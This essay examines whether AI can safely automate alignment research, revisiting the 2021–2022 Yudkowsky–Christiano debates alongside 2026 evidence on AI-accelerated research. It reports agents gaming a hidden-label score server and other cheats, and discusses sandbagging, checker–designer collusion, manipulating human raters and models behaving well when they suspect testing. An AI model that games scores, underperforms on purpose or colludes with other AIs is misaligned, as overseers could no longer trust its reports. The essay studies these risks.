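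Both experiments used an automatic score to measure how good the work was. Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly because they could be scored this way, which makes the research comparatively safe to automate. On harder questions, such as how to find out what a model knows but does not report, human judges could miss an agent's errors. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls scored problems "number-go-up tasks" and argues that AI companies are automating more and more of them in capabilities research, where suitable benchmarks exist and data companies sell practice tasks. Safety research needs more benchmarks of its own. Even with better benchmarks, people would have to decide which scores are worth raising, and some questions are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will still work on a smarter model.

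Christiano's critic had predicted this difficulty. It limits how far the two experiments support Christiano's seventh disagreement, because their large gains came in the part of alignment research that most resembles capabilities research. Wen and colleagues say the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measurements. They hope a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let AI move on to problems that nobody can score, but the failed transfer to Sonnet suggests they do not have one yet.

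### Useful agents that cheat

The agents in the first experiment also cheated. Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces and kept them on a separate server, which returned only an overall score. The agents worked out labels from the score by picking the five examples they were least certain about, changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell. Each question had two possible answers, so this revealed the right one.

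The agents were meant to improve the student's judgement on the programming problems, but they wrote tests and ran the programs to see which worked. They also grouped the programs by the AI model that had written them and learned which groups were more often correct. On the mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was usually right. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models with different random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.

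The authors had not predicted any of these tricks. When they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and kept cheating.

So systems can be useful for alignment research and untrustworthy at the same time. This is awkward for both sides of the 2021 argument, which mostly asked whether AI would become useful before it became catastrophically dangerous. These agents endangered nobody, and nothing in the account suggests that they wanted anything beyond a higher score. The team could still get real discoveries from them by testing their ideas on fresh data. Someone using the same agents to judge whether a superintelligence was safe would have no such data, and the agents' habit of scoring well without doing what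 the score was meant to measure would matter much more.

An AI that withheld its best work would be harder to catch than one that inflated its score. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes in its news for one week in November that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A model that did so for lack of skill would just be less helpful. If it underperformed deliberately, it would be the case Christiano's critic described, an AI that fails on purpose in a field where its training gave developers little to compare its work with. That would also upset the two-rate calculation, because the same model could keep speeding up capabilities research at full strength.

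### How much faster the companies are moving

Christiano's seventh disagreement concerns the point at which AI can double the pace of AI research. There is now evidence that Anthropic has come close to that point or passed it. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the company between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

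The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

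The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these figures to estimate that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). That is consistent with attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. If the total acceleration is only 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model.

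Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the rate of progress of a company's models requires much more than doubling its researchers' output. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total rate. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, which brings her estimate to roughly ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

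A tenfold gain in labour is already very different from the small contributions in Christiano's first stage. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when AI has plausibly caused progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before it contributed much to its own development. The company has told prospective investors that it may meet this threshold imminently. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

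Google DeepMind has made a looser claim. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports his remarks and also links self-improvement to more frequent releases.

In that article, self-improvement covers any help that AI gives scientists in designing, training and debugging its successors. Such help can be large without making progress faster than before. If discoveries keep getting harder, a company needs more and more research labour just to maintain a steady rate of progress, and AI may be supplying that labour. More frequent releases do not prove that progress is faster, because each model may improve less on the one before. METR's estimate is better evidence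 of a speed-up because outsiders made it with unusual access, but one company's redacted record is a weak basis for claims about the whole industry.

### How the forecasts of 2021 and 2022 have fared

Christiano's 2022 statements predicted the order of events fairly well. Agents were producing and testing alignment ideas by April 2026, some months before METR reported a doubling at Anthropic. Even that doubling was far from runaway self-improvement. His seventh disagreement also made a stronger claim, that AI could by then greatly accelerate alignment research, but the evidence supports this only for problems where results can be scored. METR measured capabilities, and two experiments on selected problems are not enough to give a comparable figure for alignment.

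The year's proofs are evidence against the view Christiano attributed to Yudkowsky, that runaway self-improvement comes first. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's own comment about the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky denied that AI could safely do the kind of research that would save the world, and fixing known faults in existing models is much easier than that. He also told Ngo that iterated amplification was unlikely to exist before the world ends, and that he expected any safety benefit in Ngo's training schemes to come from keeping tasks limited. Limited tasks did make the agents' cheating easier to find.

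Ngo was right that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems without a catastrophe first. But he expected this from systems far short of general intelligence, and it came from general-purpose models of the kind that also run alignment experiments. His view that useful AI help would come before dangerous AI therefore looks less secure than it did when each grand challenge had a separate program. As with Yudkowsky's red and blue cars, whatever makes a general-purpose model a better safety researcher will probably make it better at other things too.

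The interval may be shorter than any of them suggested. Lifland and colleagues expect that by some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. On those forecasts, little more than a year separates a doubled pace of research from AI that outclasses its supervisors. Lifland and colleagues do not think companies are on track to align even the first of these systems, and they want the industry to pause.

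Christiano has become more worried too. In an interview summarised by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He expects better grading and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AIs will find the solution while they are rapidly improving one another.

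## Whether people can check alignment work done by an AI

If AI systems propose a way to align their successors, people will have to tell whether it works or only appears to. In the September 2021 chat, the guests suggested giving people AI help with the checking, having them check the AI's arguments instead of its designs, and requiring mathematical proof. Yudkowsky objected to each suggestion for a different reason.

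### Helping the checkers

Yudkowsky's usual example of a useful output was a design for nanosystems. The AI would produce DNA sequences for proteins, or a long string of bits for a factory built from those proteins, and he thought nobody could reliably work out what the result would do. A guest suggested scalable oversight as the natural remedy, in which people let AI do simple, well-specified tasks that they can already check, then use that help to check harder ones.

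Yudkowsky replied that he had seen no plausible account, for any particular system, of how steps that people can oversee add up to a powerful result that they can't oversee but can still trust. People can look at the Python code and the numbers inside the network, he said, but they have to get from there to a nanosystem design they can trust. He didn't think that promising the checkers help from AI explained how they would do this.

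One candidate mechanism was iterated amplification, in which each new model learns to copy the answers of a slower team of humans and AIs. Yudkowsky objected that the copying is imperfect. He gave no figures, but even small losses would matter if they built up. If each round of training kept 99% of whatever made the team's answers trustworthy, ten rounds would keep about 90% of it and a hundred rounds about 37%. The losses need not build up if the overseers notice bad answers and correct them before the next round. But then amplification depends on people being good at spotting errors, which is the ability it was meant to give them.

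When Rohin Shah was pointed to the chat log that November, he found little in it about how hard alignment is. In the exchange MIRI published, he told Yudkowsky he wanted claims about which kinds of mind produce intelligent behaviour, or about specific ways of building a superintelligence. He found one clear candidate, the claim that a superintelligence pursuing its own goals would find ways to manipulate people, and he agreed with it for misaligned systems. He thought the remark about amplification might be another, though he called it an assertion.

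In the list of reasons for pessimism he published in June 2022, Yudkowsky also argued that human checkers are hard to trust because their mistakes follow patterns. A hundred people who each err at random on 30% of questions will almost always reach the right answer by majority vote. If sixty of them share a misconception, the majority will be wrong, and recruiting more people like them won't help. An AI that learns from their ratings will learn the misconception too. Yudkowsky told Shah that such an AI could test whether it earned higher ratings by misleading people, find that it did, and correctly conclude that misleading them was part of its objective.

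Christiano accepts much of this. In a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he lists ten difficulties that his research centre had described. One is that an AI trained on human judgements will eventually learn people's errors. Another is that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on, in a way they could not recognise however long they examined its plan. He also says that most known training methods seem to work only for questions people could answer themselves with much more computing power. That may not be enough for an AI that knows things people would never work out.

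### Checking the argument instead of the design

The next suggestion in the chat was to check the AI's reasoning. A person who couldn't design a nanosystem or explain why it was safe might still be able to follow someone else's explanation.

Yudkowsky said that an untrustworthy superintelligence could write a convincing argument for something false. He also expected that it could affect its readers directly, in ways he wouldn't understand even if someone told him what had happened. People would therefore need a reason to think the AI was aligned before reading its arguments, and he asked where they would get one.

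The guest answered that people would not start with a superintelligence. They would take a slower route and automate only the steps they could check. Even a model that turned out more capable than intended would be acceptable if they used it only inside boxes it couldn't get around, and a box is easier to secure when the task is well specified. Yudkowsky thought this route far too slow, but that objection is separate from his warning about reading. The warning applies when the author is much cleverer than the reader, a situation the guest proposed to avoid.

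Yudkowsky's 2022 list makes the broader claim that no AGI output could be both powerful enough for a pivotal act and possible for people to check before using it. He argued that a powerful AI considers options people don't, and that its actions take effect in a world people only partly understand. If it proposes a plan that people could not have worked out, it must, in his view, be using facts they lack. He compared this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. That person could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on physical laws nobody had discovered yet.

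Even if people could not have found a solution, they may still be able to check it. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how to factor 8,051. The medieval observer could also switch the air conditioner on and feel the air, but he could not rule out unpleasant side effects beforehand. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans that people can't first try on a small scale, and a plan for acting on the whole world is an extreme case.

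Shah and Yudkowsky came back to this in November, because Ngo had suggested an AI that only states plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this made little difference. Shah first took him to mean that any plan for building nanosystems was dangerous whoever wrote it, which seemed obviously false if the author meant well. He later realized Yudkowsky meant that a misaligned superintelligence would choose a plan that convinced its readers and still served its own goals, so reading the plan would not make anyone safer. Yudkowsky's example of what people would have to read was megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators placing trillions of atoms.

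Shah thought reading an AI's plans was of some use. If people carry out the plan, a harmful one has to be complicated enough that they don't notice where it leads, and producing it takes a cleverer AI than would otherwise be needed. He considered it "non-trivially probable" that measures like this would keep working until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed partly about how clever an AI has to be before people can no longer follow its plans, and neither had a measurement of that.

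Yudkowsky complained that optimists are vague about what the AI is supposed to produce. He said they picture recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but a hint to a mathematician when asked how safe it is. When he asked Shah what a safely narrow AI could do for alignment, Shah suggested an assistant that gives understandable names to the parts of a neural network, one that rewrites the network as readable Python, and one that searches for inputs on which a model behaves badly.

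People have a fair chance of checking these outputs. They can run the Python and compare its answers with the network's, or give the model the suspicious input and watch what it does. Yudkowsky did not deny this. He said that using such tricks to see inside networks had always been the plan, but he expected it to fall short because people can't learn from a warning how to build a safe system, a point he later made in his story about DeepMind. Shah replied that the bad inputs could also be used as training data to change the system. Yudkowsky had his own list of similar ideas, and at the usual success rate of 5% he expected about three in sixty to work. So the disagreement over the kind of help Shah proposed was about whether it would be enough.

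### Setting one AI against another

Shah also asked why Yudkowsky was so pessimistic about a person and an AI supervising another AI together. Shah himself saw a problem in that an AI has information about its own thinking that its supervisors lack. Similarly, a student can get away with plagiarism even when the teacher is cleverer, because the student knows more about how the essay was written. Shah thought debate, interpretability and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour could probably deal with the problem.

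Yudkowsky wanted a concrete version, so Shah described training two copies of a network to debate before a human judge. They would start with theorems and questions of fact, then move on to questions such as whether a minimum wage is a good idea. Finally, they would debate the next step in a pivotal act, such as emailing a DNA sequence to a laboratory and mixing the proteins that came back. Yudkowsky asked what the judge should do if each AI said that the other's plan was murderous. Shah answered that if the training had generalised perfectly, a large tree of arguments and replies would justify the right plan in terms people could understand. Yudkowsky said he flatly disbelieved the scheme.

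One of his reasons, given in the 2022 list, is that the AI checking the work might collude with the AI that did it. Suppose one AI designs a nanosystem and another checks the design. Secretly, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a motive to approve, and the people relying on it would never know about the bargain.

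In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano replies that realistic proposals mostly do not depend on what the AIs want. Developers would keep training until they found a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. He expects early AI systems to be so messy that they would have to study one another by watching behaviour, much as people do, so they are unlikely to strike a bargain by reading each other's code. He also doubts that AI will become superhuman at manipulating people before it becomes superhuman at research, because developers will train it mainly for research and give it research tools, and many copies will work on research together, whereas a single copy would often be trying to manipulate the judge.

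These are reasons to expect a period in which debate works, but Christiano says that either of the two abilities could easily come first. A judge also has no obvious way to notice when the period has ended, because a debate that misleads the judge may look just like one that doesn't.

Shah and Yudkowsky did not test debate against these objections, because Yudkowsky expected it to fail sooner. He thought that networks trained on huge amounts of text would not learn to reason like a clever engineer before some other kind of AI ended the world. If he was wrong about that, he expected amplification to fail at the copying step. He allowed that fairly small changes to the design of language models might invalidate his prediction. Shah expected developers to find a way for models to think longer about harder questions, and they have since done so. Models descended from GPT now prove famous theorems,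 so Yudkowsky's objection about reasoning is much weaker, and the doubts about copying and judging matter more than they did in 2021.

### What a proof would have to prove

Steve Omohundro wanted a safety guarantee that didn't depend on a human judge. He told Yudkowsky that computers can check mathematical proofs with little computation. A 500-line checker could rapidly verify all 38,000 theorems in MetaMath, a system for writing proofs that computers can verify. An early AI prover called GPT-F could already prove 56% of them, and he expected similar systems to soon prove anything a mathematician could prove in a day. He thought developers could then define limits on an AI's behaviour, have AI prove that a program stays within them, and eventually build hardware that runs only programs with such proofs. He would start with very strict limits and relax them only when a proof showed that doing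 so was safe.

Yudkowsky could not see how to prove that a system like DeepMind's MuZero would accept correction or wasn't trying to harm people. He asked, "What kind of theorem? What the heck would it say?" MuZero consists of huge arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret. Even if researchers found a more readable kind of AI, they would still need an informal argument that a goal written in its code means what people intend in the outside world.

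Omohundro thought these problems sounded more social than technical. He regarded today's networks as a temporary and wasteful fashion, and pointed out that provable bounds on numerical calculations typically take only about twice as much computing as ordinary calculations. A guest answered that such proofs cover what happens inside the calculation, but not what it means or what it will cause. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that the danger to people's lives had never come from rounding errors.

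Omohundro then gave the example of a robot butler that must not leave the house. Engineers can describe the robot's position and the boundary of the property mathematically, and prove that the control program never sends the robot across it. He estimated that a formal proof is about five times as long as the informal argument it replaces. He wasn't sure how to constrain a system's use of language, and mentioned Facebook's recent trouble with a system that applied a racist label to a video.

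The robot butler is a good test of both positions. The proof would be useful, but it would assume that the map is right and the position sensor works. It would also cover only one way the robot could cause harm. The robot could obey the theorem and still talk a visitor into doing something terrible, and nobody has a formula for that kind of harm. Yudkowsky said that the statements people can prove are of a different type from the ones they need to be true, and that even if this gap can be closed, people would still have to close it.

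Christiano's view of checking is almost entirely right for machine-checkable proofs, as volunteers showed in November 2026 by checking the Riemann proof in Lean. Nobody has to trust the author or even follow the argument. Yudkowsky is right that this confidence extends only to the statement the proof establishes. Proofs can help alignment with tasks such as keeping a program on particular hardware or showing that a compiler works correctly, but they can't yet show that a mind has good intentions.

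### Asking the AI for the answer

In the *Transcript* of an early 2023 question session with Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, the host Ryan Sean Adams asks Yudkowsky about the most direct form of AI help, which is to give the alignment problem to a reasonably intelligent, perhaps almost superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence could certainly solve the problem if it wanted to. But he argues that the suggestion makes no progress, because people who had built an AI that wanted to give them the right answer must already have solved alignment.

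He repeated his view that nanotechnology would be a safer subject to give an AI than alignment, and added that people would struggle to tell whether an AI was lying about alignment. Using himself as an example, he said listeners would find it hard to tell whether he was telling the truth about alignment, but easier to check his claims about the tensile strength of sapphire.

This differs slightly from what he said in 2021, when nanosystem designs were his standard example of something people could not check. The two statements are compatible if he meant that people can check individual facts about materials but not everything a complete design would do. By the same reasoning, though, people can check some individual claims about alignment. For example, testing whether a certain prompt makes a certain model lie is much more like measuring the strength of sapphire than like evaluating a theory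 of how superintelligent minds behave.

The charge of circularity also depends on how capable the AI is. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for aiming at AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, rather than at superintelligence. Leike had proposed the same target as a "minimal viable product". Building such an AI should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it might be much easier. If it is, people would be using the solution to a smaller problem to work on a larger one.

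Carlsmith also answers Yudkowsky's 2021 question to the guest about where people would get a reason to trust the AI before reading its work. He separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it, and notes that people normally do both. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because an ordinary person would find it hard to invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's checks may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss a bug the employee has deliberately hidden, so it helps to know whether the employee is honest.

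People could study the process behind an AI's work by seeing how the model behaves outside its training. Suppose they can judge physics problems of difficulty levels one and two but not three. They can train the model on level one, see whether it does honest work on level two, and use the result to estimate how it will do on level three. They can also look inside the model for signs of deception. Both methods give evidence but not certainty, and a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could behave well on level two because it knows people are watching.

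Carlsmith admits that scheming changes the problem a great deal, because checkers then have to catch deliberate sabotage, and even perfect checkers can't judge good research that an AI deliberately withholds. He hopes that scheming won't arise in the systems developers want to use, or that developers can detect and prevent it. His view is close to Yudkowsky's on getting safe work out of an AI that is scheming. The prospect seems "quite scary" to him, and he thinks it would probably need very good methods of checking the output itself.

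### Why some results are easier to check than others

In his nineteenth disagreement, Christiano says Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to alignment research is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues from practical experience of research and development that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field, but he gives no examples. Two items later, he says this point isn't part of his central hopes for alignment.

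His claim fits best where a result can be checked directly, as the factors of a number can be by multiplying them. Many safety claims cannot be checked this way because they cover every situation a system might meet. If an AI reports that a certain prompt makes a model help with a crime, a person can try the prompt. To check a report that no such prompt exists, the person would have to repeat the search, and could still miss one. AIs that look for flaws are therefore easier to trust when they find one than when they find nothing.

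Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. He thinks this kind of judgement has a strong record because experiments test ideas against the facts and people are fairly good at checking mathematics. Fields do worse where these aids are weak. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to the living brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

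A lot of alignment research belongs to these two groups. If an AI proposes a training method to make a model flatter its users less, people can train the model that way and count how often it flatters users. Anthropic similarly scored its automated researchers by how far their methods closed the gap between a faulty model's safety score and a perfect one. Christiano's view holds for this kind of result as long as people test it on fresh data and the AI hasn't found a way to raise the score without fixing the fault.

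It holds less well once people draw conclusions about safety from the score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this step could go badly wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage anything. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, had also co-written the original debate proposal eight years earlier. The paper examines a plan close to the one many laboratories favour, in which developers build agents that can write code, run experiments, design tests and try to break models. The developers confirm that the agents aren't pursuing a hidden objective, though the agents might still cheat on an occasional task.

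Bowkis and colleagues worry about "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They think alignment research involves many of these tasks, so AI agents' work on it will contain errors that nobody detects. Developers could then produce a persuasive but catastrophically misleading safety assessment and accidentally release a misaligned system.

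Alignment work is hard to check partly because nobody can measure alignment directly. Researchers use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, probes that read a model's internal activity, and small models deliberately trained to misbehave. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, people can combine correct results of this kind into a wrong conclusion if they misjudge how strongly the uncertainties in those results are correlated.

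An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the results are independent, its chance of passing all five is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose all five tests rely on the model not realising that it is being tested, and there is a 5% chance that it does realise and behaves perfectly throughout. Its chance of passing each test can still be 10%, but its chance of passing all five is now about 5%, or 5,000 times as high. A reviewer who carefully checked each of the five reports would find nothing wrong with any of them. The shared assumption is a realistic concern, since Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found that the model had suspected a test without saying so.

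People can often check what an experiment found. Yudkowsky mainly doubts what they infer from it about a system more dangerous than any they have tested. Christiano partly agrees. He expects researchers to learn a lot from trial and error, but he also thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without having solved alignment, so product failures won't force them to solve it in time. He concludes that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions.

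### Arguments about systems that don't exist yet

Carlsmith calls this last kind of work conceptual research. One example is an argument that a model that has been honest whenever people could check it will stay honest once it can overpower them. Nobody can safely test this by experiment, and the argument contains too many informal ideas for a computer to check, so people mostly have to think it through. Carlsmith also counts philosophy and forecasting the distant future as conceptual research, and thinks people have been much worse at reaching agreement in such subjects than in science.

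Alignment researchers already disagree about which existing human work is good, so a company that wants AI to match the best experts would first have to decide whose opinion of the experts to use. If it trains the AI on one group's ratings, the AI may learn to cater to that group's assumptions. Carlsmith also doubts that AI help can always enable people to evaluate work beyond their expertise. He doesn't expect a large team of ordinary online workers to be able to judge a new piece of string theory, even if they divide the problem into small parts and listen to AIs debate it. String theorists might be in the same position if the AI were far enough ahead of them. He thinks checking the work is substantially easier while the AI is only as good as top human researchers.

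It is also hard to find out how often the checkers are wrong. When Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits in 2018, they could report the judge's accuracy because they knew which digit each image showed. Nobody has an answer key for claims about future superintelligence. Researchers could plant mistakes in arguments and count how many the checkers catch, but this would only measure how well they find mistakes that somebody had already thought of.

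To get around this problem, Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first. AI systems could run a huge number of experiments on debate, on tools for interpreting what happens inside a model, and on how honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones. People would then have better methods for judging conceptual work when they automate that too. He is also somewhat reassured that companies will spend heavily on learning to evaluate such work, because they need to evaluate business strategies and biology research as well. But he warns that they may learn too late, after AI has automated most of the research that makes it more capable.

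A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* questions whether more effort can remove this disadvantage, since capabilities research may be easier to automate as a matter of logic. The commenter argues that companies can ultimately judge capabilities research by objective measures, such as revenue from AI or, later, the world's output of chips and electricity, and can recover from a failure and try again. Alignment research has to rely on human judgement that may be faulty, and a bad enough failure is permanent.

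Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to doubt Carlsmith's order of work as well. Deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about future models is itself a fuzzy task, so some of the conceptual difficulty arises at the experimental stage. Better experiments would still leave fewer questions to settle by argument, but someone would have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to build a system that nobody could stop. Yudkowsky's doubts are well founded for that decision, and Christiano's experience from other fields is a poor guide to it, because engineers in those fields can usually test the finished product and survive if it fails.

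People can more easily check evidence that a system is dangerous. Carlsmith values automated research partly because it could produce such evidence even if no AI ever became good enough to solve alignment. Showing that a model lies to its testers requires only one clear case that others can reproduce without trusting the AI that found it.

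## How other researchers received the pessimism

MIRI published the transcript of the September chat in November 2021. Many of its readers worked in the field whose output Yudkowsky had called mostly fake or pointless. Those who complained generally agreed that advanced AI could kill everyone, but they objected to his verdict on the field, the odds he gave, or the way he wrote about both. At first they tended not to separate these objections.

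### The quarrel under the transcript

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, posted a comment that he labelled a rant. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky dismissed everyone else's alignment work, and that people took the dismissal so seriously even though MIRI itself had kept choosing research that was only very indirectly related to alignment. He thought MIRI's leaders had worked on the puzzles that fascinated them, made little progress, and then declared that everyone else was failing too. He wanted them to try aligning neural networks, and said nobody had ever given a good argument that prosaic alignment was impossible.

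Rob Bensinger welcomed the challenge and described the transcript as a preface to more explanation from MIRI. He reasoned that if Yudkowsky was pessimistic about many approaches at once and Shimi was optimistic about all of them, they must disagree about something more basic. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, asked Shimi how the work on prosaic alignment was supposed to lead to success. Shimi at first thought this was the wrong question, but he named work he found promising. One example was John Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks learn much the same abstractions as people do, which would make alignment far easier if true.

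Shimi was wrong that MIRI dismissed everything. Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky had liked Wentworth's post enough to have MIRI's newsletter promote it. Shimi's other examples included Paul Christiano and Stuart Armstrong, whom Yudkowsky had singled out for praise in the chat, and Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI. MIRI was also helping to fund Armstrong's research.

Bensinger thought Shimi had mixed real feelings with clearly false claims, such as that MIRI had contempt for anyone not doing decision theory and logic. Another commenter told Bensinger that he had a poor idea of how MIRI looked from outside. He then granted that MIRI did have a low opinion of most alignment work on machine learning, and that it had once put nearly all its effort into theory, so he could see where the impression came from.

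One participant offered to bet that, for almost any experiment, a typical person at MIRI would find the result less informative about alignment than the participant did, and usually not informative enough to be worth the trouble. On this account, MIRI would want researchers to spend much more time thinking and much less time experimenting. Someone who expects so little from experiments has little reason to be impressed that AI agents can now run them.

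Shimi later apologised for the tone and framing of his comments, which he called "needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable". He credited Richard Ngo with persuading him to apologise. He kept his underlying concerns and pointed readers to people who had expressed them better. One commenter called the apology "an unhealthy obeisance" and accused Yudkowsky of writing in ways that lower the standing of people who disagree with him.

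### Hard, impossible and doomed

Ngo thought the commenters were having two debates at once, one about how hard the alignment problem is and the other about how powerful prosaic techniques are. He compared Yudkowsky to a person worried about ageing. A crowd arrives, says it agrees with him, and proposes ways to cure cancer with radiotherapy. When the person tells them their work doesn't address the core problem, they think he means that radiotherapy doesn't work against cancer.

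Ngo believed most of the disagreement was about the first question. Shimi thought more of it was about the second, and pointed out that people who actually work on ageing use fairly ordinary techniques. To find out, Ngo suggested asking researchers how likely an AI catastrophe would be if nobody did any more work aimed at alignment. He expected very different answers. If one researcher said 90% and another said 20%, and both thought current techniques would halve the risk, they would agree about the techniques, but the first would still see a 45% chance of catastrophe and the second 10%.

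A supporter of AI-assisted alignment could accept everything in the ageing comparison and still hope that today's methods are good enough for an AI research assistant.

Shimi had also called the debate one-sided, because every researcher he knew outside a small group at MIRI thought prosaic alignment was possible, even if very hard. Ngo thought this was far too strong, given how people select themselves into the field. He said that by the same standard, the debate over whether alignment is a problem at all would be one-sided the other way, since 95% of machine-learning researchers either saw no problem or expected an easy solution. Another commenter corrected that figure using a 2016 survey of people in AI, in which 39% called alignment an important problem and 33% thought it was harder than most other problems in the field.

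Other commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky had not said prosaic alignment was impossible. One read him as saying that it almost certainly wouldn't happen, because people are bad at things. Another preferred the word "doomed", which covers both how hard the problem is and whether people will solve it before somebody builds AGI. A third connected this to the deadline in the chat, where any approach that takes more than about two years longer than building an unaligned system comes too late. A method that would certainly work after ten years of effort would be possible but still doomed on that schedule.

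So Shimi's majority and Yudkowsky could both be right, and anyone who demands proof of impossibility from Yudkowsky misunderstands his position. He still needed to give people an argument about the schedule, though.

A commenter called Vaniver defended the pessimism. Vaniver thought Yudkowsky's record was strongest in identifying problems and understanding their structure, and that the people who understand a situation best may well end up the most pessimistic about it. Vaniver imagined engineers trying to build a bridge to the moon. Their metals are too weak, so they develop stronger ones and can soon build taller towers. But the moon moves relative to the Earth, so no single rigid bridge could connect the two, and the engineers' real progress on metals doesn't bring them any closer to the moon.

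The analogy shows how a whole field might be wasting its time, but not that alignment research is doing so. Everybody can see why the moon bridge fails, but Shimi complained that nobody had given an explanation he found convincing of why prosaic alignment would fail too. Another commenter compared giving up on prosaic methods to deciding from a study of one's own genes that exercise will never build muscle, and recommended going to the gym for a month anyway. Similarly, the commenter suggested, MIRI's core staff could spend an hour a month working on a problem such as corrigibility, pay somebody to write it up, and publish the results, including the failures.

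### The April essay

The "Death With Dignity" essay drew more than 500 comments. In a prominent one, a user called AI_WAIFU rejected the slogan regardless of the odds. AI_WAIFU wrote that, on an emotional level, trying to help humanity die with dignity was "tantamount to giving up". The user argued that people who expect to lose gracefully will not fight as hard, and did not want to look back on having had death with dignity as a goal if humanity survived.

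AI_WAIFU was objecting to an attitude and gave no competing estimate of the chance of survival. Bensinger liked both AI_WAIFU's comment and Yudkowsky's essay. He thought the comment guarded against losing motivation and the essay against losing touch with reality. He advised people to try both attitudes and keep the one that worked for them, and said he would not recommend the dignity framing to everyone doing good work on long-term risks.

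Vaniver again took Yudkowsky's side, using the analogy of someone who decides in youth to build a time machine because success would be immensely valuable. The evidence turns against the project, but the stakes seem too high to give up, so the person keeps making plans that only make sense if time travel is possible. Someone with smaller ambitions might have built a flying car. Vaniver read the essay as an attempt to show people where the battle line really was, so that they could fight there.

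Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, kept Yudkowsky's strategy but replaced the slogan with a phrase from card games. When Ladish searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives, which did not make him want to work harder. He was very confident that the phrase was counterproductive for him, somewhat confident that "play to your outs" was useful for people like him, and not very confident that it was a better slogan in general.

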